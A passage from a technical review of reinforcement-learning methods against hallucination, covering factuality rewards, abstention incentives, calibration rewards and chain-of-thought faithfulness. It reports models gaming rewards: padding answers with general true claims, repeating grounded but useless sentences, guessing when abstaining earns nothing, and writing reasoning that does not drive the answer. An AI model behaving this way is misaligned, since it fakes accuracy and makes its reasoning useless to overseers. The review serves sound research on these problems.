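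A model can raise the share of true claims without becoming more informative. One easy way is to write less, since a single safe fact scores as well as fifty correct ones. Another is to change the subject. In an early experiment, the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" got the reply that he is an immigration attorney, followed by many correct facts about immigration law. The researchers therefore designed a reward with three parts:

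$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, B,$$

where $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ the number that the evidence supports. $B$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. A response in the wrong format gets −1. The first part rewards accuracy, the second detail and the third relevance. Adding 1 to $T$ also discourages very short answers, because one correct claim out of one scores 0.5, while fifty out of fifty score 0.98.

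After a short stage of imitation training, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different weights for detail ($\lambda$) and relevance ($\mu$). The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Supported share of claims | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
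| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The reported 23.1-point fall in the hallucination rate corresponds to a rise in supported claims from 45.0% to 68.1%. The model with this result was rewarded for accuracy and relevance but not for detail, so the improvement did not require the full three-part reward. The version with the highest share of supported claims was also the least useful, because it padded its answers with true but general statements. Padding returned in the last row of the table for a similar reason. With $\lambda=0.1$, going from 20 supported claims to 40 adds 0.067 to the reward, two-thirds of what relevance adds.

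Imitation training followed by an older preference method reached almost the same accuracy, 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time, so reinforcement learning mainly helped keep the answers relevant. The evaluation used a different version of VeriScore from the training, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to exploit one judge, but no people checked the claims. VeriScore also scored only the final answers, so training did not directly reward true statements in the chain of thought.

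### Checking each step against a source

Li and Ng's remedy, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization, rewards the chain of thought as well as the final answer. It needs a passage of evidence for each question, which they took from Wikipedia. A small verifier scores each sentence of the reasoning 1 if the passage supports it, −1 if the passage contradicts it, and 0 if it does neither. The method adds the average of these scores to the usual reward for a correct answer, and GRPO computes an advantage from the total.

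The method then adjusts the advantage sentence by sentence. Suppose a passage gives Einstein's dates, and a response reads: "Einstein was born in 1879. He lived to 86. So he died in 1965." If the response's advantage is −0.9, ordinary GRPO discourages all three sentences equally. This method gives the first sentence +0.9, because the passage supports it, and leaves the other two at −0.9. Likewise, a false sentence in a response with a positive advantage gets a negative advantage.

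Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on 2,000 such questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. Truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, correct choices on HaluEval from 48.0% to 83.0%, and accuracy on MATH-500 from 35.7% to 75.5%. Ordinary GRPO on the same data did less well on HaluEval, so the step scores account for some of that gain. But HaluEval's questions come from HotpotQA, which also supplied part of the training data, so the larger of the two factual gains was on familiar material.

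*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's reasoning stays true to a document supplied with the question. The paper calls this faithfulness, but Lee and Hockenmaier's term for it is groundedness. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, 67.4% of answers to questions about news articles agreed with the article, but only 6% of reasoning chains had no ungrounded sentences.

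Training that model with an outcome reward made its answers more grounded but its reasoning chains less grounded. The improvement in answers did not extend to Qwen3-1.7B, whose share of grounded answers over five datasets fell from 90.1% to 81.8%, even though its answers matched the references slightly better. An outcome reward can evidently teach a small model to reach the expected answer without relying on the document.

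Their method, FaithRL, checks each sentence as Li and Ng's does. At the first ungrounded sentence, it cuts off the chain and has the model try again from the last grounded one. The original and the new version share a beginning, so any difference in reward applies only to the sentences after the cut. When the final answer is correct, each sentence also gets its own score of 1 or −1. The model soon learned to raise its total score by repeating grounded but useless statements, so the researchers had to add penalties for redundancy.

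With those penalties, the share of ungrounded sentences in chains with correct answers fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for the distilled model and from 8.3% to 5.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. Answers also improved, and 91.5% of Qwen3-1.7B's were now grounded. All the models had fewer than two billion parameters, and larger ones may exploit step rewards in other ways.

A grounded answer can be false even when the source is accurate. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, give the example of a document stating that the novel *1984* was published in 1949. A model that relies on it may answer that Orwell wrote the book in 1949, when he wrote it in 1948. Conversely, an answer that contradicts a mistaken document may be correct.

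Their judge therefore works in two stages. It first checks whether a sentence agrees with the documents, then reasons about whether the sentence is true, using both the documents and what it learned in training. When they used it as a reward, together with a second model that judged usefulness, the correctness of the answers improved by up to 30.3%. But its F1 score for finding false sentences was only 0.345, compared with 0.319 for an ordinary judge of steps, so it must miss many false sentences, flag many true ones, or both.

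## Whether the model learns to say it does not know

A model that lacks a fact and cannot look it up can only guess or abstain. Training may teach it when to abstain, depending on how the grader scores "I don't know", but the usual outcome reward scores that answer as a failure.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability $p$ of being correct scores $p$ on average, while abstaining scores 0. Guessing is never worse than abstaining, and is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that this holds whatever the model's beliefs about the correct answer. OpenAI's article for general readers, also titled *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), uses the example of a stranger's birthday. A guess of "September 10" has a 1 in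 365 chance of being right. On average, a model that guesses on 365 such questions gets one right and 364 wrong, which still scores higher than a model that abstains every time.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, a guess earns

$$p - c(1-p)$$

on average, which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c=1$, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be correct. With $c=3$, the threshold is 75%. A model with a 60% chance of being correct gains 0.2 points on average by answering when $c=1$ and loses 0.6 when $c=3$.

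Suppose a GRPO group of 16 responses contains one lucky guess, ten wrong guesses and five abstentions. Training reinforces the lucky guess and discourages the abstentions as much as the wrong guesses. If all eleven guesses had been wrong, the model would have learned nothing from the group. Training therefore never encourages abstention, and it discourages abstention whenever another response in the group is correct.

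Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining, and developers choose their data and algorithms partly to raise those scores. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini is ahead by two points on accuracy, but if one point were deducted for each wrong answer, it would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

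Kalai and colleagues trace the gaps in the model's knowledge to pre-training rather than to this incentive. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from the others. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could turn those errors into abstentions, but a reward that scores errors and abstentions the same does not encourage this.

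### Objections and a test

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that a model only computes the next token and never chooses whether to answer, so incentives affect the style of its output but not whether it makes things up. But "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and training can make it more or less likely on particular questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the incentive argument and extends it to training on human preferences, since people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

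A more serious criticism is that the theory does not distinguish between false answers given because the model can't retrieve the fact and those given because training has rewarded it for not abstaining. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) proposes a preregistered comparison between obscure but real items and unanswerable ones. The model should be about equally unable to retrieve either, but the honest response to each is different.

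Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tests whether accuracy scores discourage a simple safeguard. Each model answers a question twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. The net score below gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, averaged over the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA.

| Model | Accuracy without safeguard | Accuracy with safeguard | Net score without safeguard | Net score with safeguard |
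|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy and raised every model's net score, so a developer who watched only accuracy would reject it.

The paper recommends stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adjust to the stakes. The models adjusted somewhat. GPT-5's net score without the safeguard rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt explained the rule. With penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Telling a model the penalty for an error is evidently not enough if the model overestimates its chance of being right. The paper also acknowledges that real users rarely state a threshold.

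### Abstention lost and regained

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how ordinary reinforcement learning changes how often models say they don't know. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, using PPO and a reward for correct answers. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. They then tested the models on questions that have no answer.

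All four models abstained less after training. On unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% after. The other three ended at 1% or less.

As a remedy, Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini make problems unanswerable by removing a condition or making it vague, and rewarded "I don't know" only on those problems. In one altered problem, someone erased a number from a set of consecutive positive integers, and the rest average 35 and 7/17. The original problem included the condition that the set starts with 1, so the set must be the integers 1 to 69 and the erased number must be 7. Without that condition, erasing 37 from the integers 27 to 44 also fits. The model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37. The model trained on unanswerable problems noted that many combinations would fit, and abstained.

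The next table compares ordinary training with training in which unanswerable problems replaced 10% of the data. Each cell lists the result of ordinary training first.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable word problems | Abstained on unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
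| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The three larger models recovered well, with a modest loss of accuracy on solvable problems. Accuracy on MATH-500 did not change for the Qwen models and fell by 3 points for Llama. The losses on AMC23 look worse, but that test has only 40 questions. The smallest model lost 10 points there without learning to abstain, so caution can't explain all of the drop. That model abstained on about 90% of the unanswerable questions only after training on a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems.

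The factual questions, such as "where are all aliens located?", are far from anything in the mathematics training. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge. The evidence for that is weaker than the 99% score makes it seem, because none of the factual questions were answerable, and a model that always answered "I don't know" would score 100%. Only the mathematics tests included answerable questions. On those tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct clearly learned to tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones, since it abstained on most of the unanswerable problems while still solving 72% of MATH-500.

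The reward also keeps part of the original incentive to guess, because "I don't know" still earns 0 on a solvable problem that is too hard for the model. Let $u$ be the chance that a problem is unanswerable, as far as the model can tell, and $p$ the model's chance of being correct if the problem has an answer. On average, abstaining earns $u$ and answering earns $(1-u)p$. If 10% of problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, abstaining is better only when $p$ is below 1/9. At 50%, abstaining is better for any $p$ below 1. This may be why accuracy falls more when a large share of problems is unanswerable. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%.

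Some of the supposedly unanswerable problems had answers, too. When two of the researchers checked a sample, they found that o3-mini had made only 87% of the problems unanswerable. On problems that still had answers, training rewarded the model for giving up when it might have solved them.

### A separate score for abstaining

The most direct way to change the incentive is to score an abstention below a correct answer but above a wrong one. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore $c=1$, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining if the model is more than 50% likely to be correct.

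GRPO applies that threshold by comparing the responses in a group. If a group of four contains one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers, the mean reward is −0.25, and the advantages are +1.51 for the correct answer, +0.30 for the abstention and −0.90 for each wrong answer. With two correct answers and one wrong one, the abstention's advantage would be −0.30. In general, training encourages abstention on a question when wrong answers outnumber correct ones in the group, and discourages it when the reverse is true.

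Wei and colleagues compared this reward with one that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, so rewards of 1 and 0 would have the same effect. The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, which the models answered without any documents.

| Model | Reward in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
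| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Correct or not | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Separate score for abstaining | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Correct or not | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Separate score for abstaining | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

This is strong evidence for the incentive argument, because only the reward differs between the two trained versions. Rewarding only correct answers almost eliminated abstention. Both models gave more correct answers and more wrong answers than before.

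After training with a separate score for abstaining, about 60% of the answers each model gave were correct, up from 27% for Qwen and 38% for Llama. Overall accuracy was 10 points lower for Qwen and 6 points lower for Llama than with the ordinary reward, and 8 to 10 points lower when the models could read retrieved documents. A developer who reports only accuracy would again prefer the version that guesses.

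The trained models still guessed too often on hard material. The reward makes answering worthwhile only above a 50% chance of being right, but on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Llama answered 8.2% correctly and 16.0% wrongly. Wei and colleagues also trained Llama by imitation to answer "I don't know" to every question it had failed 256 times in a row. That version gave fewer correct answers than the one trained with the separate score (19.9%) and more wrong ones (33.5%).

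### Scoring stated confidence

A fixed penalty builds one threshold into the model, but a doctor and a quiz player need different ones. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to state its confidence along with its answer. Let $a$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $q$ be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

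$$R = a - (q-a)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. A correct answer stated with 90% confidence scores 0.99, and a wrong one scores −0.81. At 10% confidence, the scores are 0.19 and −0.01.

If the answer has a chance $p$ of being correct, the average reward is

$$p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right],$$

which is highest when $q=p$. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being correct. Its average reward is then $p^2$, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

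Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another common measure for forecasts, can also favor deliberately wrong answers, even if the reward for correctness remains. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would average $0.5-0.69=-0.19$, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence would get 0.

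Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on HotpotQA questions, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. A model has a calibration error of 0 if its answers at 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time, and the same is true at every other confidence level.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
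|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Outcome reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Outcome and confidence (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training with the outcome reward, the model was wrong on 37% of HotpotQA questions and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had stated complete certainty in every answer. Its calibration error also matched its error rate on the other datasets, where it was wrong 46% of the time. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones. The comparison is a little unfair, because ordinary training never required the model to state its confidence. Asking it to analyze its uncertainty first reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only slightly, to 0.34.

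RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. In mathematics, it reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects, where the error was still large at 0.21. The model could also state high confidence in two contradictory answers. Damani and colleagues' model doesn't abstain by itself, so a user or a program has to decide, for example, to treat any answer below 75% confidence as "I don't know".

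### Questions about things that do not exist

Testing abstention on real facts is difficult because researchers can't easily tell what a model knows. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) avoided this problem by using 62,411 invented terms and entities, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Delta Air train crash". They recombined parts of real names and kept only combinations that did not occur in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A language model then judged whether each response abstained, and any response that did not was counted as a hallucination.

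How often models wrongly accepted an invented concept depended heavily on the wording of the question. Six widely used open models did so 16.2% of the time when asked whether the concept existed, but 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, a recent commercial model, the rates were 6% and 42%, respectively, on a subset of invented terms. A model may therefore correctly answer a direct question about whether something exists, but still go along with a user who assumes it does.

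Jung and Gonen report that reasoning models hallucinated more than others, but their main comparison is between unrelated models. One of the two reasoning models is a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Gemma 3 12B, which is not a reasoning model, did worse than either reasoning model.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B allows a better comparison because the researchers ran the same model at two levels of reasoning effort. Averaged over questions about existence, meaning, date and place, its hallucination rate fell from 47% at low effort to 29% at medium effort for invented terms, and from 51% to 42% for invented entities. The researchers excluded the many medium-effort attempts that ran out of space before giving an answer. If those were mostly attempts where the model would have made something up, the true improvement is smaller.

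A low rate doesn't always mean good judgment, because the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. Abstaining responses can also contain inventions, as chains of thought can. When asked about the Delta Air train crash, Qwen3-8B correctly replied that it did not appear to be a known event, but then described a 2017 train derailment near Atlanta's airport that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstaining responses by hand and found false claims in 17% of them.

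### How current models compare

The best current figures come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its benchmark, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced with 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software, gives models no access to search. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. If a model gives $C$ correct, $W$ wrong and $P$ partly correct answers, and abstains $A$ times, the three measures are

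$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{C}{N},\qquad \text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{C-W}{N},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{W}{W+P+A},$$

where $N$ is the total number of questions. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. It is not the share of all its answers that are wrong, although the name suggests that.

In November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero on Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience benchmark, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that always abstained would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5 at high effort tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The change of version does not explain the improvement, because Artificial Analysis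 removed questions that had become too easy.

The two figures for Fable 5.2 imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, since 79 − 12 = 67. It failed to get 21% of the questions right. Its hallucination rate, the share of those questions on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, is therefore about 12/21, or 57%. Yet 87% of its complete answers were correct (79 out of 91), because it had the correct answer to most of the questions.

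Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so they answered at most 4% of all the questions wrongly. However, their net scores are at most 64, so their accuracy can't be much above 65%. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%. Presumably a model that small can answer few of the questions correctly and has a low rate mostly because it abstains.

Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. A hypothetical model with 60% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate would answer 1.6% of the questions wrongly. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, it scores 58 and Fable 5.2 scores 67. With a penalty of 3, it scores 55 and Fable 5.2 scores 43.

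A leaderboard cannot show which training step caused these differences, because Anthropic and Google may have used different pre-training data, model sizes, rewards for abstaining and human preference data. Any of these could change how much a model knows or how readily it guesses. Results for one model at different levels of effort are easier to interpret. When effort increased from high to maximum, Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 77% to 79% and its net score from 64 to 67. It gave slightly more correct answers and no more wrong ones, so longer reasoning did not make it guess more recklessly.

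## Whether the model uses the reasoning it writes

A chain of thought can be valid without being faithful, because the model may have reached the answer first, from memory or by a shortcut, and then written a justification. Miracle steps suggest that something like this happens, since the model seems to have recalled the answer. The gap in the working is visible in those cases, but a better-written justification would look the same as real working.

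Whether the model uses the reasoning it writes may not matter for a single answer, because a valid argument from true premises proves its conclusion no matter how the model arrived at it. But people also read a chain of thought as evidence about the model. Someone who sees a model reduce 16/64 by dividing the top and bottom by 16 will expect it to handle 16/65 correctly too. That expectation has no basis if the model had memorized 1/4. Similarly, if the model didn't use its written reasoning, readers can't rely on that reasoning to tell them whether a bias or a hint influenced the answer.

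### Two measures

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measures two properties of a chain of reasoning. A chain is causally important if the model's answer depends on it, and sufficient if another model can work out the answer from the chain alone. A chain can have one property without the other, because a model may write detailed working that doesn't affect its answer, or may depend on a chain too vague for another model to follow.

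To measure causal importance, they cut the chain short and make the model answer immediately. Suppose the model wrote a chain of $T$ tokens for question $q$ and then gave the answer $y$. Let $p_k$ be the probability that it gives $y$ after only the first $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ the probability after the whole chain. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big).$$

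Here, Bernoulli($p$) describes a yes-or-no event with probability $p$, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. With $m=(p_k+p_T)/2$, it equals

$$H(m)-\frac{H(p_k)+H(p_T)}{2},\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The divergence is 0 when the two probabilities are equal, and at most 1 with these base-2 logarithms.

The three invented models in the table all write the same three-step chain and answer 1/4. The steps are "16 ÷ 16 = 1", "64 ÷ 16 = 4", and "so the top is 1 and the bottom is 4". The cuts come after each step instead of each token to keep the arithmetic short.

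| How the model gets the answer | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | Divergence from $p_3$ at each cut | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By dividing | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.531, 0.147, 0 | 0.226 |
| Mostly from memory | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.014, 0.004, 0 | 0.006 |
| Entirely from memory | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The text is identical in all three cases, so reading it would not reveal the difference. One weakness of the score is that it averages over the whole chain. If the first model added seven sentences of rechecking that left the probability at 0.90, its CIR would fall from 0.226 to 0.068, even though its answer depended just as much on the division. A low score can come from padding as well as from an answer chosen in advance.

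To measure the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), the researchers delete every instance of the answer from the chain. They then ask GPT-4o-mini for the answer twice, once with the question and the chain and once with only the chain. SR is 1 if the two replies agree and 0 if they differ. If the problem is to simplify 16/64, "16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4" would probably pass, while "divide by the greatest common factor" would fail because it contains no numbers. Yu and colleagues call this a permissive test, since a chain can pass with steps missing. It also doesn't test whether the reasoning is valid, so a chain that crosses out the sixes could pass.

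### What the outcome reward did

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with an outcome reward on 40 kinds of puzzle that a program can grade. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 and ended below 0.1 on 18, and sufficiency fell on 17. Tasks that started with low scores rarely improved much.

Sufficiency and causal importance both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. Across all tasks, accuracy gains correlated with sufficiency gains (rank correlation 0.57). Their correlation with gains in causal importance was only 0.17 and not statistically significant, so a model can evidently get much better at a task without depending more on the reasoning it writes.

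On geometry problems, the trained model wrote out slopes and line equations, then calculated where the lines cross. Its answer depended on these results, and another model could reach the same answer by following them. On problems that require a series of operations on a matrix, such as mirroring and cropping it, accuracy also improved, but the model's written reasoning shrank to a general plan or a partial restatement of the instructions. It no longer showed the matrix after each operation, and both scores for the reasoning fell.

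To test whether writing out the reasoning helped, the researchers trained a second set of models that had to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, these models did 5 points better on average than the reasoning models. On tasks where at least one score had ended high, the reasoning models did 18 points better. This is good evidence that low scores mean the model has mostly learned to do the task without its chain of thought.

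*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that RLVR can make chains of thought more faithful without rewarding faithfulness, but that this depends strongly on the training data.

### Two remedies

The first remedy is to have the model imitate a few good chains of reasoning before reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both scores had been close to zero, including matrix rotation and small sudokus. They had OpenAI's o3-mini write out solutions as if teaching a student, and trained the model to imitate the steps but not the final answers. Without examples, causal importance ended near 0.05 and sufficiency below 0.1. Two to eight examples raised causal importance to about 0.2–0.3 and sufficiency to about 0.45–0.5. With 64 examples, they reached about 0.4 and 0.65. With 512, sufficiency rose to about 0.75, while causal importance stayed at about 0.4.

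Accuracy also improved, from about 30% with no examples to between 50% and 63% with larger sets. So written reasoning can help on these tasks. The model had not found a useful way to write its reasoning, so the outcome reward had nothing to reinforce, as in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment with Countdown.

The second remedy needs no expert examples. It adds one of the two scores to the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}}+\alpha\,\text{SR}\qquad\text{or}\qquad R=R_{\text{outcome}}+\beta\,\text{CIR}.$$

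With $\alpha$ or $\beta$ set to 1, rewarding either score generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. The steady accuracy is a little surprising for sufficiency, because a wrong answer with a sufficient chain then gets the same reward as a correct answer with an insufficient one.

A model could exploit the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its chain, which would give the second model the question anyway. To check for this, the researchers deleted paraphrases of the question before scoring, and sufficiency still improved. A model could also raise its causal reward by leaving the answer open until the last line. But the chains contained more intermediate results from the task, which suggests that the improvement was at least partly real.

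Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a similar reward for reasoning chains that carry information about the model's output. The reward requires neither labels nor a judge to read the chains, and it made them more relevant to the final answer even in models whose reasoning had not been deliberately degraded.

### Training on reasoning about the wrong problem

Even meaningless text can affect a model's answer. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, repeating "Let me think." many times improved a model's recall of facts. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested a more extreme case by training models on reasoning from other problems.

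The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The training examples came from A*, a standard search algorithm that first explores the cell with the lowest sum of distance already traveled and estimated distance left. A*'s log of the cells it considered served as the chain of thought. A program could replay any log a model wrote and reject it at the first illegal move, such as stepping into a wall.

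The models had about 380 million parameters and learned only from mazes, with no earlier training on language. Some learned from examples with each maze's own log, and others from examples with swapped logs, where the maze and the path were correct but the log between them described a different maze. The researchers then trained all the models further with GRPO. The table shows results on new mazes of the type each model had trained on.

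| Mazes | Logs in training | Solved before GRPO | Valid logs among solved mazes, before | Solved after GRPO | Valid logs among solved mazes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.1% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| With loops | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| With loops | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

A model trained on paths alone, with no logs, solved only 10% of the mazes without loops. Writing a log therefore helped greatly, even when the log was for a different maze. Swapping a small share of the logs lowered accuracy, but swapping a larger share brought it back up. The researchers infer that consistent training examples matter more than correct ones.

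The third row is the most direct evidence about outcome rewards. GRPO raised the share of mazes solved by 33 points, while the share of solved mazes with valid logs fell by almost half. The newly solved mazes can't explain the whole drop, because the share of all mazes solved with a valid log also fell, from about 46% to 39%. The abstract's claim that GRPO brought no improvement in validity is too strong, since the model in the first row improved slightly. On another type of maze without loops, that model's share of valid logs rose from 87.4% to 92.9%.

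This differs from the training run by Wen and colleagues, where the share of sound chains rose. Their theorem may explain the difference, because it holds that outcome rewards favor sound reasoning only if it succeeds more often than unsound reasoning. The swapped models show that in these mazes an invalid log can lead to the right path at least as often as a valid one. A language model that has read millions of worked solutions differs because its written steps have usually had some connection to the answers that follow. The replay program is also strict, since one illegal move invalidates a log thousands of tokens long. Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar log-swapping results for Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, but they do not claim that a chain of thought can never have a readable meaning.

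One way to understand this is to treat the chain as the model's working memory. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the tokens carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, and that this state need not match the English a person reads in them. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) supports this for arithmetic. Removing everything from the chains except numbers and symbols made little difference to performance. When multiplying two 5-digit numbers, the model did slightly better when special tokens with no readable meaning replaced the written intermediate results.

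On this account, a model that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 may depend on having written the 1 and the 4, but not on the reason it gave for them. It would then reach the same answer whether it wrote "divide by 16" or the invalid "cross out the sixes".

### Planted errors

Another way to test whether a model uses its written reasoning is to insert a mistake into it. The mistake should not affect the answer if the model doesn't use the reasoning, but it will lead to a wrong answer if the model relies on the reasoning and doesn't correct the mistake.

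In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B competition problems and made it continue from a first step, written by GPT-4o-mini, that contained one error. One such step gave each interior angle of a regular polygon with $n$ sides as $180n/(n-2)$ degrees instead of $180(n-2)/n$. For a seven-sided polygon, the wrong formula gives 252 degrees instead of about 129, which is visibly too large.

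| Training | Ordinary problems solved | Problems with a planted error solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% |
| GRPO with an outcome reward | 41% | 19% |
| The same, with errors planted in some training examples | 41% | 24% |

The difference between 20% and 19% is one problem out of 100, which is too small to support the abstract's claim that ordinary reinforcement learning made the model more susceptible to misleading steps. A more informative result is that training added 10 points on ordinary problems and nothing on problems with a planted error. The model became better at mathematics but apparently no better at noticing errors in its working. Training on flawed beginnings may help, although Amjith and colleagues acknowledge that the error bars for 24% and 19% overlap.

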